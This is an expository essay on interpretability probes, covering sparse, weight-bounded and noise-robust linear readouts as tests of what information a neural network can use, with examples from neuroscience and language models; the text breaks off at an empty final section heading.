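# Sparse, bounded and noise-robust probes as tests of what a network can use

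## What a constrained readout is meant to show

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a chosen property from the internal activity of a brain or an artificial neural network. The property might be the orientation of a striped pattern in front of an animal, or the tense of a verb in a sentence that a language model is processing. Neuroscientists began training such models on brain scans in the early 2000s, and several research groups applied the method to artificial networks around 2016. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened probes to thermometers, since each takes a reading at one place and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers still debate what the reading means. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe many findings from 2016 to 2019 about what information networks contain,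 and warn that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of that information.

Probes work on activations. An activation is the number that a unit of a network outputs for a given input; for a biological neuron it is the firing rate. The language models at issue here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each token separately, and a "neuron" in a language model is one unit of an MLP layer, measured just after the layer's nonlinearity. In outline, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the activations of these neurons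 as

a = σ(W γ(h) + b)

where h is the residual stream, γ a normalising step, W and b learned numbers, and σ a fixed function that squeezes negative values towards zero. Another set of learned weights then turns a into the vector that the layer adds to h.

The usual probe is a dense linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the units, s = w₁a₁ + … + w_d a_d + c, and predicts that the property is present when s is above zero. A k-sparse probe has the same form, but at most k of its weights may differ from zero, so with k = 1 it is a threshold on a single neuron. Superposition complicates any probe with few inputs. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

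### Decodable, usable, used

A property is decodable if some probe can extract it from the activations. It is usable if a later stage of the same system could extract it with its own operations. It is used if a later stage does extract it and the output depends on it. Every used property is usable and every usable property is decodable, but the converses need not hold.

Messages in cipher are decodable and, for most readers, no more than that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, mutual information being Shannon's measure of how far one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plans, while an ordinary reader gets almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure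 information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to run:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the class of probes, H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves when it guesses Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss without access to X. If V contains every function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the difference is the information that predictors in V can use, and computation can increase it. For example, decrypting a message can greatly increase this usable information, even though it adds no information in Shannon's sense.

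During training, a language model's activations can contain usable information that the model does not yet use. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the activations of Pythia-6.9B encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural before the model's final readout (the step that turns the residual stream into scores for the next token) expresses the difference. A probe and the final readout can disagree in this way because they read along different directions. On text in nine languages, attaching the readout from training step 1000 to the activations of a smaller Pythia model at step 256 cut the next-token loss by 1.50 nats, which is direct evidence that a readout of the same kind with better directions would have predicted the next token better. A similar gap can appear when a model answers a question. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear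 probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model had given a wrong one.

Evidence of use is harder to obtain. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, discuss a brain-imaging experiment in which Williams and colleagues had volunteers tell shapes apart. Shape category could be decoded from both the lateral occipital cortex and retinotopic cortex, whose cells form a map of the visual field. Decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only on trials that volunteers got right, while decoding from retinotopic cortex showed no difference between correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that behaviour depends on the lateral occipital signal, but it is still a correlation, and a region can carry information that merely accompanies whatever the brain uses. A direct test needs an intervention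 such as ablation, in which the experimenter sets a unit or direction to zero or to its mean and looks for a change in the output.

A failed probe is also weak evidence. Function vectors are directions that make a language model carry out a task when researchers add them to its activations, and *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents cases where steering works but decoding does not. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that in Nadaf's study of three model families, function vectors steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model even though three different decoders, including a two-layer probe, had all failed to find the answer.

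### Why an unlimited probe reveals little about usability

Suppose that a network computes the activations of layer 10 from those of layer 5 by some function f, and that a probe g recovers a property from layer 10. Then g(f(·)) recovers the same property from layer 5. A probe with no limit on its expressivity (the range of functions it can represent) can always take that form, with the missing layers inside the probe. The general statement is the data processing inequality. If Y → H₁ → H₂ is a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before it, then

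I(Y; H₂) ≤ I(Y; H₁)

so whatever is decodable late is decodable early. Neuroscientists call the problem "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, recall. A strong enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, and it would not follow that the retina recognises objects.

Alain and Bengio illustrated the point with a photograph of a lion beside a hex dump, a page of raw computer code. The dump holds more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. They then fitted linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error fell almost steadily, from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 after the last block. The layers in between can only have lost information about the image, so the fall in error reflected a change in the format of that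 information.

The data processing inequality requires a true chain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, note that about a third of the possible connections between pairs of visual areas exist in the primate brain, so a given area need not lie on every path from eye to action. In a transformer, the residual streams of all tokens together form a chain, but the neurons of successive MLP layers do not, because the residual stream carries information past them. A property can therefore be missing from one MLP layer's neurons and present in the next layer's.

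Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the opposite lesson from the same mathematics. If probing is meant to estimate mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound and the best-performing probe gives the tightest one, so researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. But BERT, an early transformer language model, almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. This led Pimentel and colleagues to wonder whether probing for linguistic properties was well founded, and to call for a formal definition of ease of extraction. Much of the disagreement over probe size disappears once researchers specify what they are measuring. Limiting the probe only worsens an estimate of how much information is present, but an estimate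 of usability needs a limit to represent what a particular reader can extract.

Powerful probes also have a more practical fault: they learn things of their own. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky cite work by Hewitt and Liang in which an overly expressive probe memorised random labels, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that a high-capacity probe can fit a mapping that the language model itself does not implement. Interventions do not solve this if the map stays unrestricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied maps that align a network's activations with the steps of an algorithm, and judged them by whether interventions on the two had matching effects. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily powerful maps can align any network with any algorithm. In their experiments, such maps scored 100 per cent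 on language models with random, untrained weights.

### The linear probe as a model of the next stage

The usual constraint, that the readout be linear, comes from a textbook picture of the neuron, which weights each input by the strength of its connection, adds them up, and fires if the total passes a threshold. A linear classifier computes the same kind of sum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas conclude that if a linear decoder succeeds, a downstream neuron with input from enough of the population could read out the property directly. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit". On this view, the visual system transforms information the retina already supplies until a single step is enough to act on it.

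What a linear decoder's success shows depends on how the decoder is tested. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a linear decoder that distinguishes cats from dogs. If it is trained on responses to one photograph of each animal, it should succeed on new responses to the same two photographs even in the retina, since any two images produce distinct patterns there. They expect the same with more photographs, because the decoder has one weight per response channel and can overfit to the particular images. To support a claim about the categories, the decoder would have to succeed on new cats and new dogs.

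Kriegeskorte and Douglas generally do not accept a decoder as a model of what the brain does. Unless it predicts the animal's own choice, a decoder works from responses back to stimuli, against the direction of processing. Its weights are also a poor guide to where the information is. In one of their examples, a brain scan has two voxels, the small volumes it measures. One voxel carries a signal plus noise, and the other carries only noise correlated with the noise in the first. The decoder gives the noise-only voxel a sizeable negative weight, which subtracts the noise from the signal.

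### Too limiting and too greedy

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond linear regression* that an unconstrained linear map is both too restrictive and too permissive as a model of readout. They call it "overly limiting" because real readout can be nonlinear. (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky had made a similar point in 2021 about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, and about the layers of language models.) The 2022 paper also calls the map "overly greedy" because it pools every recorded unit with whatever weights work best and can exploit information in ways that no real neuron does. Biological readout is probably sparse. When the recordings cover the whole brain, the scientist is the only plausible reader.

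Ritchie and colleagues use the primary visual cortex, V1, as their example of greed in decoders. Human V1 cells are grouped into columns by preferred orientation, on a scale of about 2 millimetres, and a typical voxel is coarser than that. Linear decoders can still recover orientation from V1 scans. One possible explanation, among several that the paper lists, is that the layout of the visual map gives voxels slight biases, and the decoder uses these instead of the columns' orientation signals. The paper also describes a case in which decoding accuracy ranks two regions in the wrong order. Classifiers identified the direction of visual motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and 65 per cent from the area V5/MT+, although V5/MT+ is the one specialised for motion.

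Both cases come from scans in which each voxel combines the activity of many cells, so the decoders' tendency to use any available signal is partly due to the measurement. Researchers studying a language model don't have that problem because they can read every activation exactly. But part of the objection still applies, because a dense probe has thousands of free weights, which can add up faint correlations from across a layer and cancel shared noise. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether any later stage could do the same.

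### Limits borrowed from neurons

As one fix, Ivanova and colleagues consider limiting how many neurons the probe can use. They doubt that brain imaging can enforce this limit, since a voxel already mixes many cells, but single-cell recordings and artificial networks avoid that problem. The proposal under test here also covers probes whose weights must stay below a fixed size or share one sign, and probes whose answers must stay correct when noise disturbs the activations. In the weighted sum s, the limit on neurons caps how many of the weights w are nonzero, the limits on weights restrict their values, and the noise requirement rules out solutions in which s only just clears the threshold.

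Requiring a probe to be sparse, bounded or robust to noise shrinks V, the family of functions it can use. Xu and colleagues prove that a family can never achieve a lower loss than a larger one that contains it, at least when both are fitted to the true distribution rather than a small sample. So a dense linear probe can also read any property that a constrained one reads well, but the reverse may not hold. Success is harder to achieve with a constrained probe, and failure is weaker evidence that the network can't use the property, because the next stage may be less constrained than the probe. How strongly success suggests that the network can use the property depends on whether the probe's limits resemble those of the stage that actually reads it, since a limit that suits a cortical cell could be wrong for a transformer layer.

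Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes on the MLP neurons of language models. They argue that a probe with so little capacity cannot memorise correlation patterns, and so offers "a more reliable signal of whether this feature is explicitly represented and used downstream". This is a good reason to believe that the feature is explicitly represented, but a much weaker reason to believe that it is used downstream, since a probe that has memorised nothing can still pick out a neuron that no later layer relies on. Two years earlier, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky had written in a footnote that one could speculate that simpler probes are more likely to identify causally relevant features, but that "this has not been shown systematically". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists as an open problem how to tell causal from merely correlated features when probing.

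## Limiting the number of neurons a probe may use

Training a k-sparse probe is a constrained optimisation problem. Suppose there are n labelled examples, where xᵢ is the vector of activations on example i and yᵢ is +1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, state the problem as

minimise Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, w·xᵢ + b) over w and b, subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ k

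where ℓ is a loss that grows as the probe's answer gets worse, b is a constant, and ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights. Once the researcher has settled on k neurons, the rest is ordinary logistic regression or a support vector machine (a similar linear classifier with a different loss), and a computer solves it in moments. Choosing the neurons is the hard part. Each MLP layer of Pythia-6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 16,384 neurons, so there are about 3.8 × 10³⁵ possible sets of ten.

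### Why the best subset is hard to find

Choosing the best subset is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make the problem hard, since a clever method may avoid checking most of them. *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (2014) proves NP-hardness for regression, where the target is a number instead of a class, using a problem called exact cover by 3-sets. That problem is to decide, given m objects and a list of triples of those objects, whether some of the triples together contain every object exactly once.

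In a simplified version of the argument, each triple becomes a neuron and each object becomes an example. A neuron's activation is 1 on the three objects in its triple and 0 on all the others. The task is to find a weighted sum of m/3 neurons that equals 1 on every example. Together, m/3 neurons respond to at most m examples, so they can cover all m only if no two of their triples overlap. The triples of the neurons in any such sum therefore solve the puzzle, and any solution gives such a sum, with every weight equal to 1.

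*Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) shows that even approximate sparse regression is hard, where the algorithm may use more variables than requested and also fit the target less closely. These are worst-case results, and real data may be much easier. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the classification problem as NP-hard too, but they report exact solutions within minutes for problems with tens of thousands of examples and features.

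### How researchers choose the neurons

The simplest method scores each neuron by the difference between its mean activation on positive examples and its mean on negative ones. It then keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. This requires only averages, and took about 0.3 seconds per run when Gurnee and colleagues compared methods. But the score depends on scale, so a neuron whose activations are ten times larger than another's scores ten times higher even if it is no more informative.

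Mutual information with the label does not have this problem. Gurnee and colleagues estimated it for each neuron from how close together examples with the same label lie, which took about 32 seconds. However, a neuron can have high mutual information with the label because of a pattern that a linear probe cannot use. For example, a neuron that takes middling values when the property is present and very low or very high values when it is absent is informative, but no single threshold on it separates the two classes.

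Mean difference and mutual information both score each neuron alone. L1 regularisation trains a dense probe on all the neurons together, with an added penalty of λ Σⱼ|wⱼ|. A weight moves away from zero only if this reduces the loss by more than λ per unit of weight, so many weights end up at exactly zero. The researcher then ranks the neurons by the absolute size of the remaining weights. Bertsimas and colleagues cite earlier work that found that L1 is good for screening features but poor for the final selection, because it keeps including irrelevant ones. In their test on gene data from 1,145 lung cancer patients, L1 selected 171 of 14,858 genes, while their exact methods selected 50 and 30 with similar accuracy.

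Adaptive thresholding prunes neurons in stages. The researcher first trains a probe on a large set of neurons, with a penalty that combines L1 with the sum of squared weights. They then keep the neurons with the largest weights, retrain the probe on those, and repeat until k neurons are left. Retraining matters because a neuron's weight can change a lot once the neurons it overlapped with are removed. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to go from k = 256 down to k = 1.

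Optimal sparse probing aims to solve the original problem exactly, with the algorithm of Bertsimas and colleagues. They add a penalty on the squared weights, ‖w‖²/2γ, and describe each subset by a vector s that has a 1 for every chosen neuron and a 0 for every other. Let c(s) be the lowest penalised loss that a probe can reach with the neurons in s. They prove that c is convex (bowl-shaped) if the entries of s may take any value between 0 and 1. A tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so for any two subsets s and s′

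c(s) ≥ c(s′) + ∇c(s′)·(s − s′)

Fitting a single probe, on s′, thus gives a lower bound on the loss of every other subset. The algorithm fits a probe on some starting subset and records this inequality, known as a cutting plane. It then finds the subset with the smallest lower bound under all the recorded inequalities, fits a probe there, and records another inequality. When that smallest bound equals the lowest loss of any probe fitted so far, no subset can do better and the search stops.

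The slope in the inequality explains how this differs from a ranking. For neuron j it is

∂c/∂sⱼ = −(γ/2)(Σᵢ αᵢxᵢⱼ)²

where αᵢ is large in size for examples that the current probe gets wrong or only just right. A neuron outside the subset therefore scores well if its activations line up with the mistakes of the neurons already inside.

Running these methods on whole layers would have taken too much computation, so Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference. For optimal sparse probing, they kept only 50 and stopped the search after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger k. The results are therefore optimal only among those 50 neurons, for one setting of the penalty on squared weights, and only when the search finished in time.

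The filter also affects how to read the comparison between methods, because it had already removed every neuron with a small mean difference. A mean-difference ranking would miss those neurons, but a joint search might have found them. At k = 8, the ranking had an average F1 of 0.890 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms), against 0.902 for optimal sparse probing and 0.906 for L1 weights. Gurnee and colleagues were impressed that such a simple method came so close, but we don't know how much better the joint methods would do on a full layer.

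### A neuron with no signal that improves the probe

A small example shows what the filter can lose. Suppose that a layer contains these two neurons:

A = y + z

B = z + e

Here y is the label, z is noise with standard deviation 1, and e is independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. Neuron A carries the label plus noise, and neuron B carries nearly the same noise but no information about the label.

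A probe on A alone outputs "present" when A is above zero. It is wrong when z exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, so it is right about 84 per cent of the time. A probe on B alone performs at chance. But A − B = y − e, and a probe on this difference fails only when e exceeds ten standard deviations, so its accuracy is practically 100 per cent. Adding B raises d-prime, the difference between the two class means divided by the standard deviation of the noise, from 2 to 20.

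B has the same mean in both classes, so its mean difference is zero apart from sampling error. It therefore ranks at or near the bottom, and the filter discards it before optimal sparse probing begins. Ranking by mutual information misses it too. L1 regularisation, adaptive thresholding and the cutting-plane search could all find B if they had the whole layer, because a probe on A makes mistakes that depend on z, and B tracks z. The best set of k neurons can include neurons that score poorly on their own.

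A language model doesn't have the trial-to-trial noise found in a brain, since the same text always produces the same activations. But another feature of the text can serve as z. In superposition, neuron A might respond to both French and medical vocabulary while neuron B responds only to medical vocabulary. Subtracting B from A would then leave a cleaner signal for French. It's not clear how often this happens in real models, and the experiments of Gurnee and colleagues can't be used to find out because of their filter.

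B is misleading in the same way as the noise-only voxel in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's example. The best linear probe on these two neurons has weights in the proportion 101 to −100, so B gets almost as much weight as A. Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014, in work on brain imaging, and offered a correction. As *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* explains, it converts the weights w into a pattern a:

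a = Σ_X w

where Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry of a is the covariance between one neuron and the output of the probe. In the example, A has variance 2, B has variance 1.01, and their covariance is 1, so

a_A = 2 × 101 − 1 × 100 = 102

a_B = 1 × 101 − 1.01 × 100 = 0

and all the credit goes to A.

Sparse probes need the same caution. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* warns that interpreting either the raw weights of such a model or the features it has selected can be severely misleading. In the example, the best 2-sparse probe selects B, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that B represents the property. Gurnee and colleagues note that a sparse probe may also leave out an important neuron because another neuron duplicates it on the probing data. They suggest removing the selected neurons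 and searching again.

B does matter for usability, though, because a later stage that reads only two neurons can reach near-perfect accuracy from A and B but not from A alone.

### Good classifiers and bad rankings

Researchers used to judge a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top k and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that this accuracy depends on both the ranking and the classifier. A good classifier can do well even with badly chosen neurons, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the ranking is good.

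Antverg and Belinkov tested this on word vectors from M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT. Each vector has 768 units, which are outputs of whole layers and so aren't MLP neurons in the sense used here. Two classifiers predicted grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and number in nine languages, from three layers, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. Each classifier also produced a ranking of the units. The linear classifier ranked them by the size of their weights. The other classifier modelled the activations of each class with a Gaussian and built its ranking greedily, adding at each step the unit that most improved its own performance. A third ranking used differences between class means and no probe. Antverg and Belinkov ran both classifiers on all three rankings, on the same rankings reversed, and on a random order.

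In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than random and random did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, the classifier mattered more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random units, or even the lowest-ranked units, than the linear classifier did with its top-ranked units. Elsewhere the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian. Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian classifier's wins largely to memorising the labels of particular words, and its losses to units whose activations did not follow a bell curve, neither of which depends on how well the units were ranked.

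With few units, the linear classifier also did better using the Gaussian ranking than using its own. This is evidence against picking a handful of neurons by their weights in a dense probe. A likely reason is that a unit's weight in a dense probe reflects what it adds alongside the other 767, which can differ a lot from what it adds in a group of ten.

Greedy selection can miss the best pair of neurons. Suppose we add a third neuron, D, to the earlier example, and it detects the label with 90 per cent accuracy and has independent noise. A greedy search for two neurons takes D first, because it is the best single neuron, and then A, for a combined accuracy of about 95 per cent. The search never tries A with B, which would have given nearly 100 per cent.

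To compare rankings fairly, Gurnee and colleagues fitted the same kind of logistic regression to the neurons each method selected. This comparison still does not show whether the network uses those neurons. When Antverg and Belinkov altered the units themselves, the mean-difference ranking identified the units that most affected M-BERT's predictions of the attribute, even though it usually had lower probing accuracy than the other rankings.

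### How much a k-sparse probe can memorise

The main argument for limiting k is that it limits memorisation. For a dense linear probe, a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the scale of the problem. Take n points in general position (no unlucky alignments), d weights and no constant term. The number of ways in which such a probe can split the points into two classes is

2 Σᵢ C(n − 1, i), for i from 0 to d − 1

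where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings, and at n = 2d the formula covers exactly half of them. When d is large, a dense probe can fit almost any random labelling of clearly fewer than 2d points and almost none of clearly more.

For a layer of 16,384 neurons, 2d is 32,768, and many probing datasets have far fewer examples than that. The programming-language dataset of Gurnee and colleagues has one averaged activation vector for each of 5,397 source files, so a dense probe on a full layer of Pythia-6.9B could probably fit any labelling of those files, including a meaningless one.

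The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which a class of classifiers can produce every possible labelling. It equals d for dense linear classifiers without a constant term. For k-sparse ones, Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, prove that the VC dimension V satisfies

k log₂(2d/k) ≤ V ≤ 2k log₂(ed/k)

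where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. With d = 16,384 and k = 10, V lies between about 117 and 242, compared with 16,384 for the dense probe. Doubling the width of the layer would double the capacity of the dense probe, but would add only 10 to the lower bound for the sparse one and 20 to the upper.

Most of the sparse probe's capacity comes from the choice of neurons. If the ten neurons are fixed in advance, the VC dimension is 10. Specifying which ten out of 16,384 takes log₂ C(16,384, 10), or about 118 bits. Combining this with Cover's formula shows that the chance that any ten-neuron probe fits 180 randomly labelled points is below one in 4,000, whereas Cover's capacity for a probe on all 16,384 neurons is 32,768 points. Limiting the size of the weights also reduces capacity, but it does so through the margin, so it belongs with the next kind of constraint.

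The amount of data needed to find the right neurons follows the same k log d pattern. Bertsimas and colleagues consider labels generated by a noisy rule that uses k of p inputs. They prove that a number of examples proportional to k log(p − k) is enough for the true inputs to give the lowest error with high probability. In their simulations, the exact search was slow and chose wrong features when examples were scarce, but it sped up and became accurate as they added more.

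Even at k = 1, the selected neuron may match the labels partly by chance. If 16,384 neurons vary independently of one another and of the label, the best of them will still match about 70 per cent of 100 random labels, or 56 per cent of 1,000. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy on examples not used to select the neuron, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new examples doesn't rule out every kind of memorisation, because the same words recur. A probe that has only learned that "the" is a determiner will label it correctly in every new sentence. This was a concern about the popular probes with hidden layers when Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

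Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, with each tag about as common as in real text. The word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and remembering its tag, so accuracy on this control task measures how well the probe memorises. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They applied the test to the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

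| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes scored almost the same on real tags, but on random tags the probe with the large hidden layer scored more than 20 points higher than the linear probe. Its high score on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, scoring 71.2 per cent on the random tags.

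The linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe had relied on that identity.

The experiments with random tags did not test k-sparse probes. A probe with a rank-10 weight matrix still reads every neuron, but first combines them into ten numbers. The capacity figures suggest that a ten-neuron probe would do poorly on random tags, since it could store yes-or-no labels for fewer than 180 words. That capacity may still matter for part of speech, because about a hundred common words make up nearly half of ordinary English text.

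Later work questioned whether random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a probe that works by prompting the language model. Other tests in the paper had suggested that this probe was the most selective, but it scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. The paper's explanation is that the control task relies on the assumption, which may be false, that a representation can't itself help with random labels.

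*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A more complex probe adds more bits to this total. The paper argues that this measure avoids the tuning that control tasks require. For a ten-neuron probe on a Pythia-6.9B layer, specifying which neurons it uses adds 118 bits.

### One neuron can track the wrong property

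Limiting k does not prevent confounding. Suppose another property agrees with the label on 95 per cent of examples, and one neuron tracks that property perfectly. A 1-sparse probe on that neuron will be 95 per cent accurate, including on held-out examples. It will also have high selectivity, because a single threshold can't memorise the random tags that a control task assigns to thousands of words. Sparsity can make confounding worse. If reading the intended property takes many neurons but a single neuron tracks the correlated property, the best 1-sparse probe will read the correlated property.

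Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for whether a name belongs to a politician. If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for political content in general. If the negative examples are random tokens, very few will be people's names, and the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people. So the negative examples have to include both political text that names nobody and the names of people who aren't politicians.

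A neuron can score highly on a probing dataset even if it responds mostly to something other than the target feature. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, on a dataset whose negative examples were random tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues counted everything that activated the neuron, they found that less than half were paper titles. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

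Some researchers now control for a particular confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an intervention that transplants a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Position therefore can't account for those scores, but the shuffle doesn't rule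 out other confounds that weren't held fixed.

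## Limiting the weights and requiring tolerance of noise

A linear probe outputs "present" when s = w·a + c is above zero. Multiplying all the weights and the constant c by the same positive number scales s without changing its sign, so the probe's output stays the same on every input. A cap on the size of the weights therefore excludes no classifiers by itself. If a probe's largest weight is 50 and the cap is 1, dividing all the weights and c by 50 produces an identical classifier within the cap. Limits on the number of nonzero weights or on their signs can exclude classifiers, because rescaling changes neither.

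A cap has an effect only when something else fixes the scale of s. This could be a required distance from the threshold, such as s ≥ 1 on every positive example and s ≤ −1 on every negative one. It could also be noise of a fixed size added after the sum, which can swamp the small signal that small weights produce. Real neurons face both conditions. *Balanced Excitation and Inhibition are Required for High-Capacity, Noise-Robust Neuronal Selectivity* (Rubin, Abbott and Sompolinsky, 2017) models a cell whose firing threshold is a fixed voltage above its resting potential. The paper distinguishes input noise, which arrives with the signal, from output noise, which comes from processes inside the cell or from unrelated inputs.

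### From noise to a limit on the weights

Suppose that each activation aⱼ carries independent noise εⱼ with mean zero and standard deviation σ_in. This adds Σⱼ wⱼεⱼ to s. The variances of independent terms add up, so

Var(Σⱼ wⱼεⱼ) = σ_in² Σⱼ wⱼ² = σ_in² ‖w‖₂²

where ‖w‖₂, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The noise in s therefore has standard deviation σ_in‖w‖₂. Let m be the distance of the noise-free s from zero on some example that the probe classifies correctly. If the noise is Gaussian, the probe gets that example wrong with probability

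Φ(−m / (σ_in‖w‖₂))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio m/‖w‖₂ is the geometric distance from the example to the decision boundary, and for the nearest example it is the margin. Requiring an error rate of at most 2.3 per cent on every example is the same as requiring a margin of at least 2σ_in. Larger weights don't help, since they increase m and the noise in the same proportion.

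They do help against output noise. If this has standard deviation σ_out, the total noise in s is √(σ_in²‖w‖₂² + σ_out²). Dividing the signal and the noise by ‖w‖₂ gives the ratio that determines the error rate:

(m/‖w‖₂) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²/‖w‖₂²)

Output noise acts like extra input noise of size σ_out/‖w‖₂. Without a cap on the weights, increasing ‖w‖₂ can make this term arbitrarily small. With a cap of ‖w‖₂ ≤ Γ, the term can't fall below σ_out/Γ.

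The relevant norm depends on the kind of noise. If every activation can shift by up to δ in either direction, the worst combination of shifts moves s towards the wrong answer by δ Σⱼ|wⱼ|, which is δ times the L1 norm, so the probe needs m > δ‖w‖₁ on every example. A probe with an L2 norm of 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it uses a single neuron, but 128 if it has equal weights of 1/128 on 16,384 neurons. Independent noise mostly cancels across the larger probe, but worst-case noise adds up, so requiring tolerance of worst-case noise favours probes that rely on few neurons.

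The preference reverses if the disturbance can concentrate on one neuron, as it does when a neuron dies. If only the total shift Σⱼ|δⱼ| is limited, to Δ, the worst change in s is Δ times the largest single weight, so capping each weight limits the damage. In *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016) describe a readout that adds the rates of two neurons, each firing at 150 Hz. If one dies, the estimate drops from 300 to 150 unless the other compensates, which they propose it does by firing twice as fast. A readout that added the rates of 400 equally active neurons would lose only 0.25 per cent of its estimate if one died.

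Researchers can also make a probe tolerant by training it on noisy copies of the activations. For squared loss, the average effect of the noise is exact:

E[(y − w·(a + ε) − c)²] = (y − w·a − c)² + σ_in²‖w‖₂²

The right-hand side is the loss of ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, with the noise variance as the strength of the penalty. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that small amounts of input noise similarly penalise nonlinear networks whose outputs change sharply with the input. In logistic regression, the penalty is approximately ½σ_in²‖w‖₂²p(1 − p) per example, where p is the probability that the probe assigns to "present", so it is largest for uncertain examples. A dense probe with an ordinary ridge penalty therefore has some tolerance of input noise. Output noise would only add the constant σ_out² to the squared loss, so it would not change the fitted weights.

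### How many random patterns a limited probe can store

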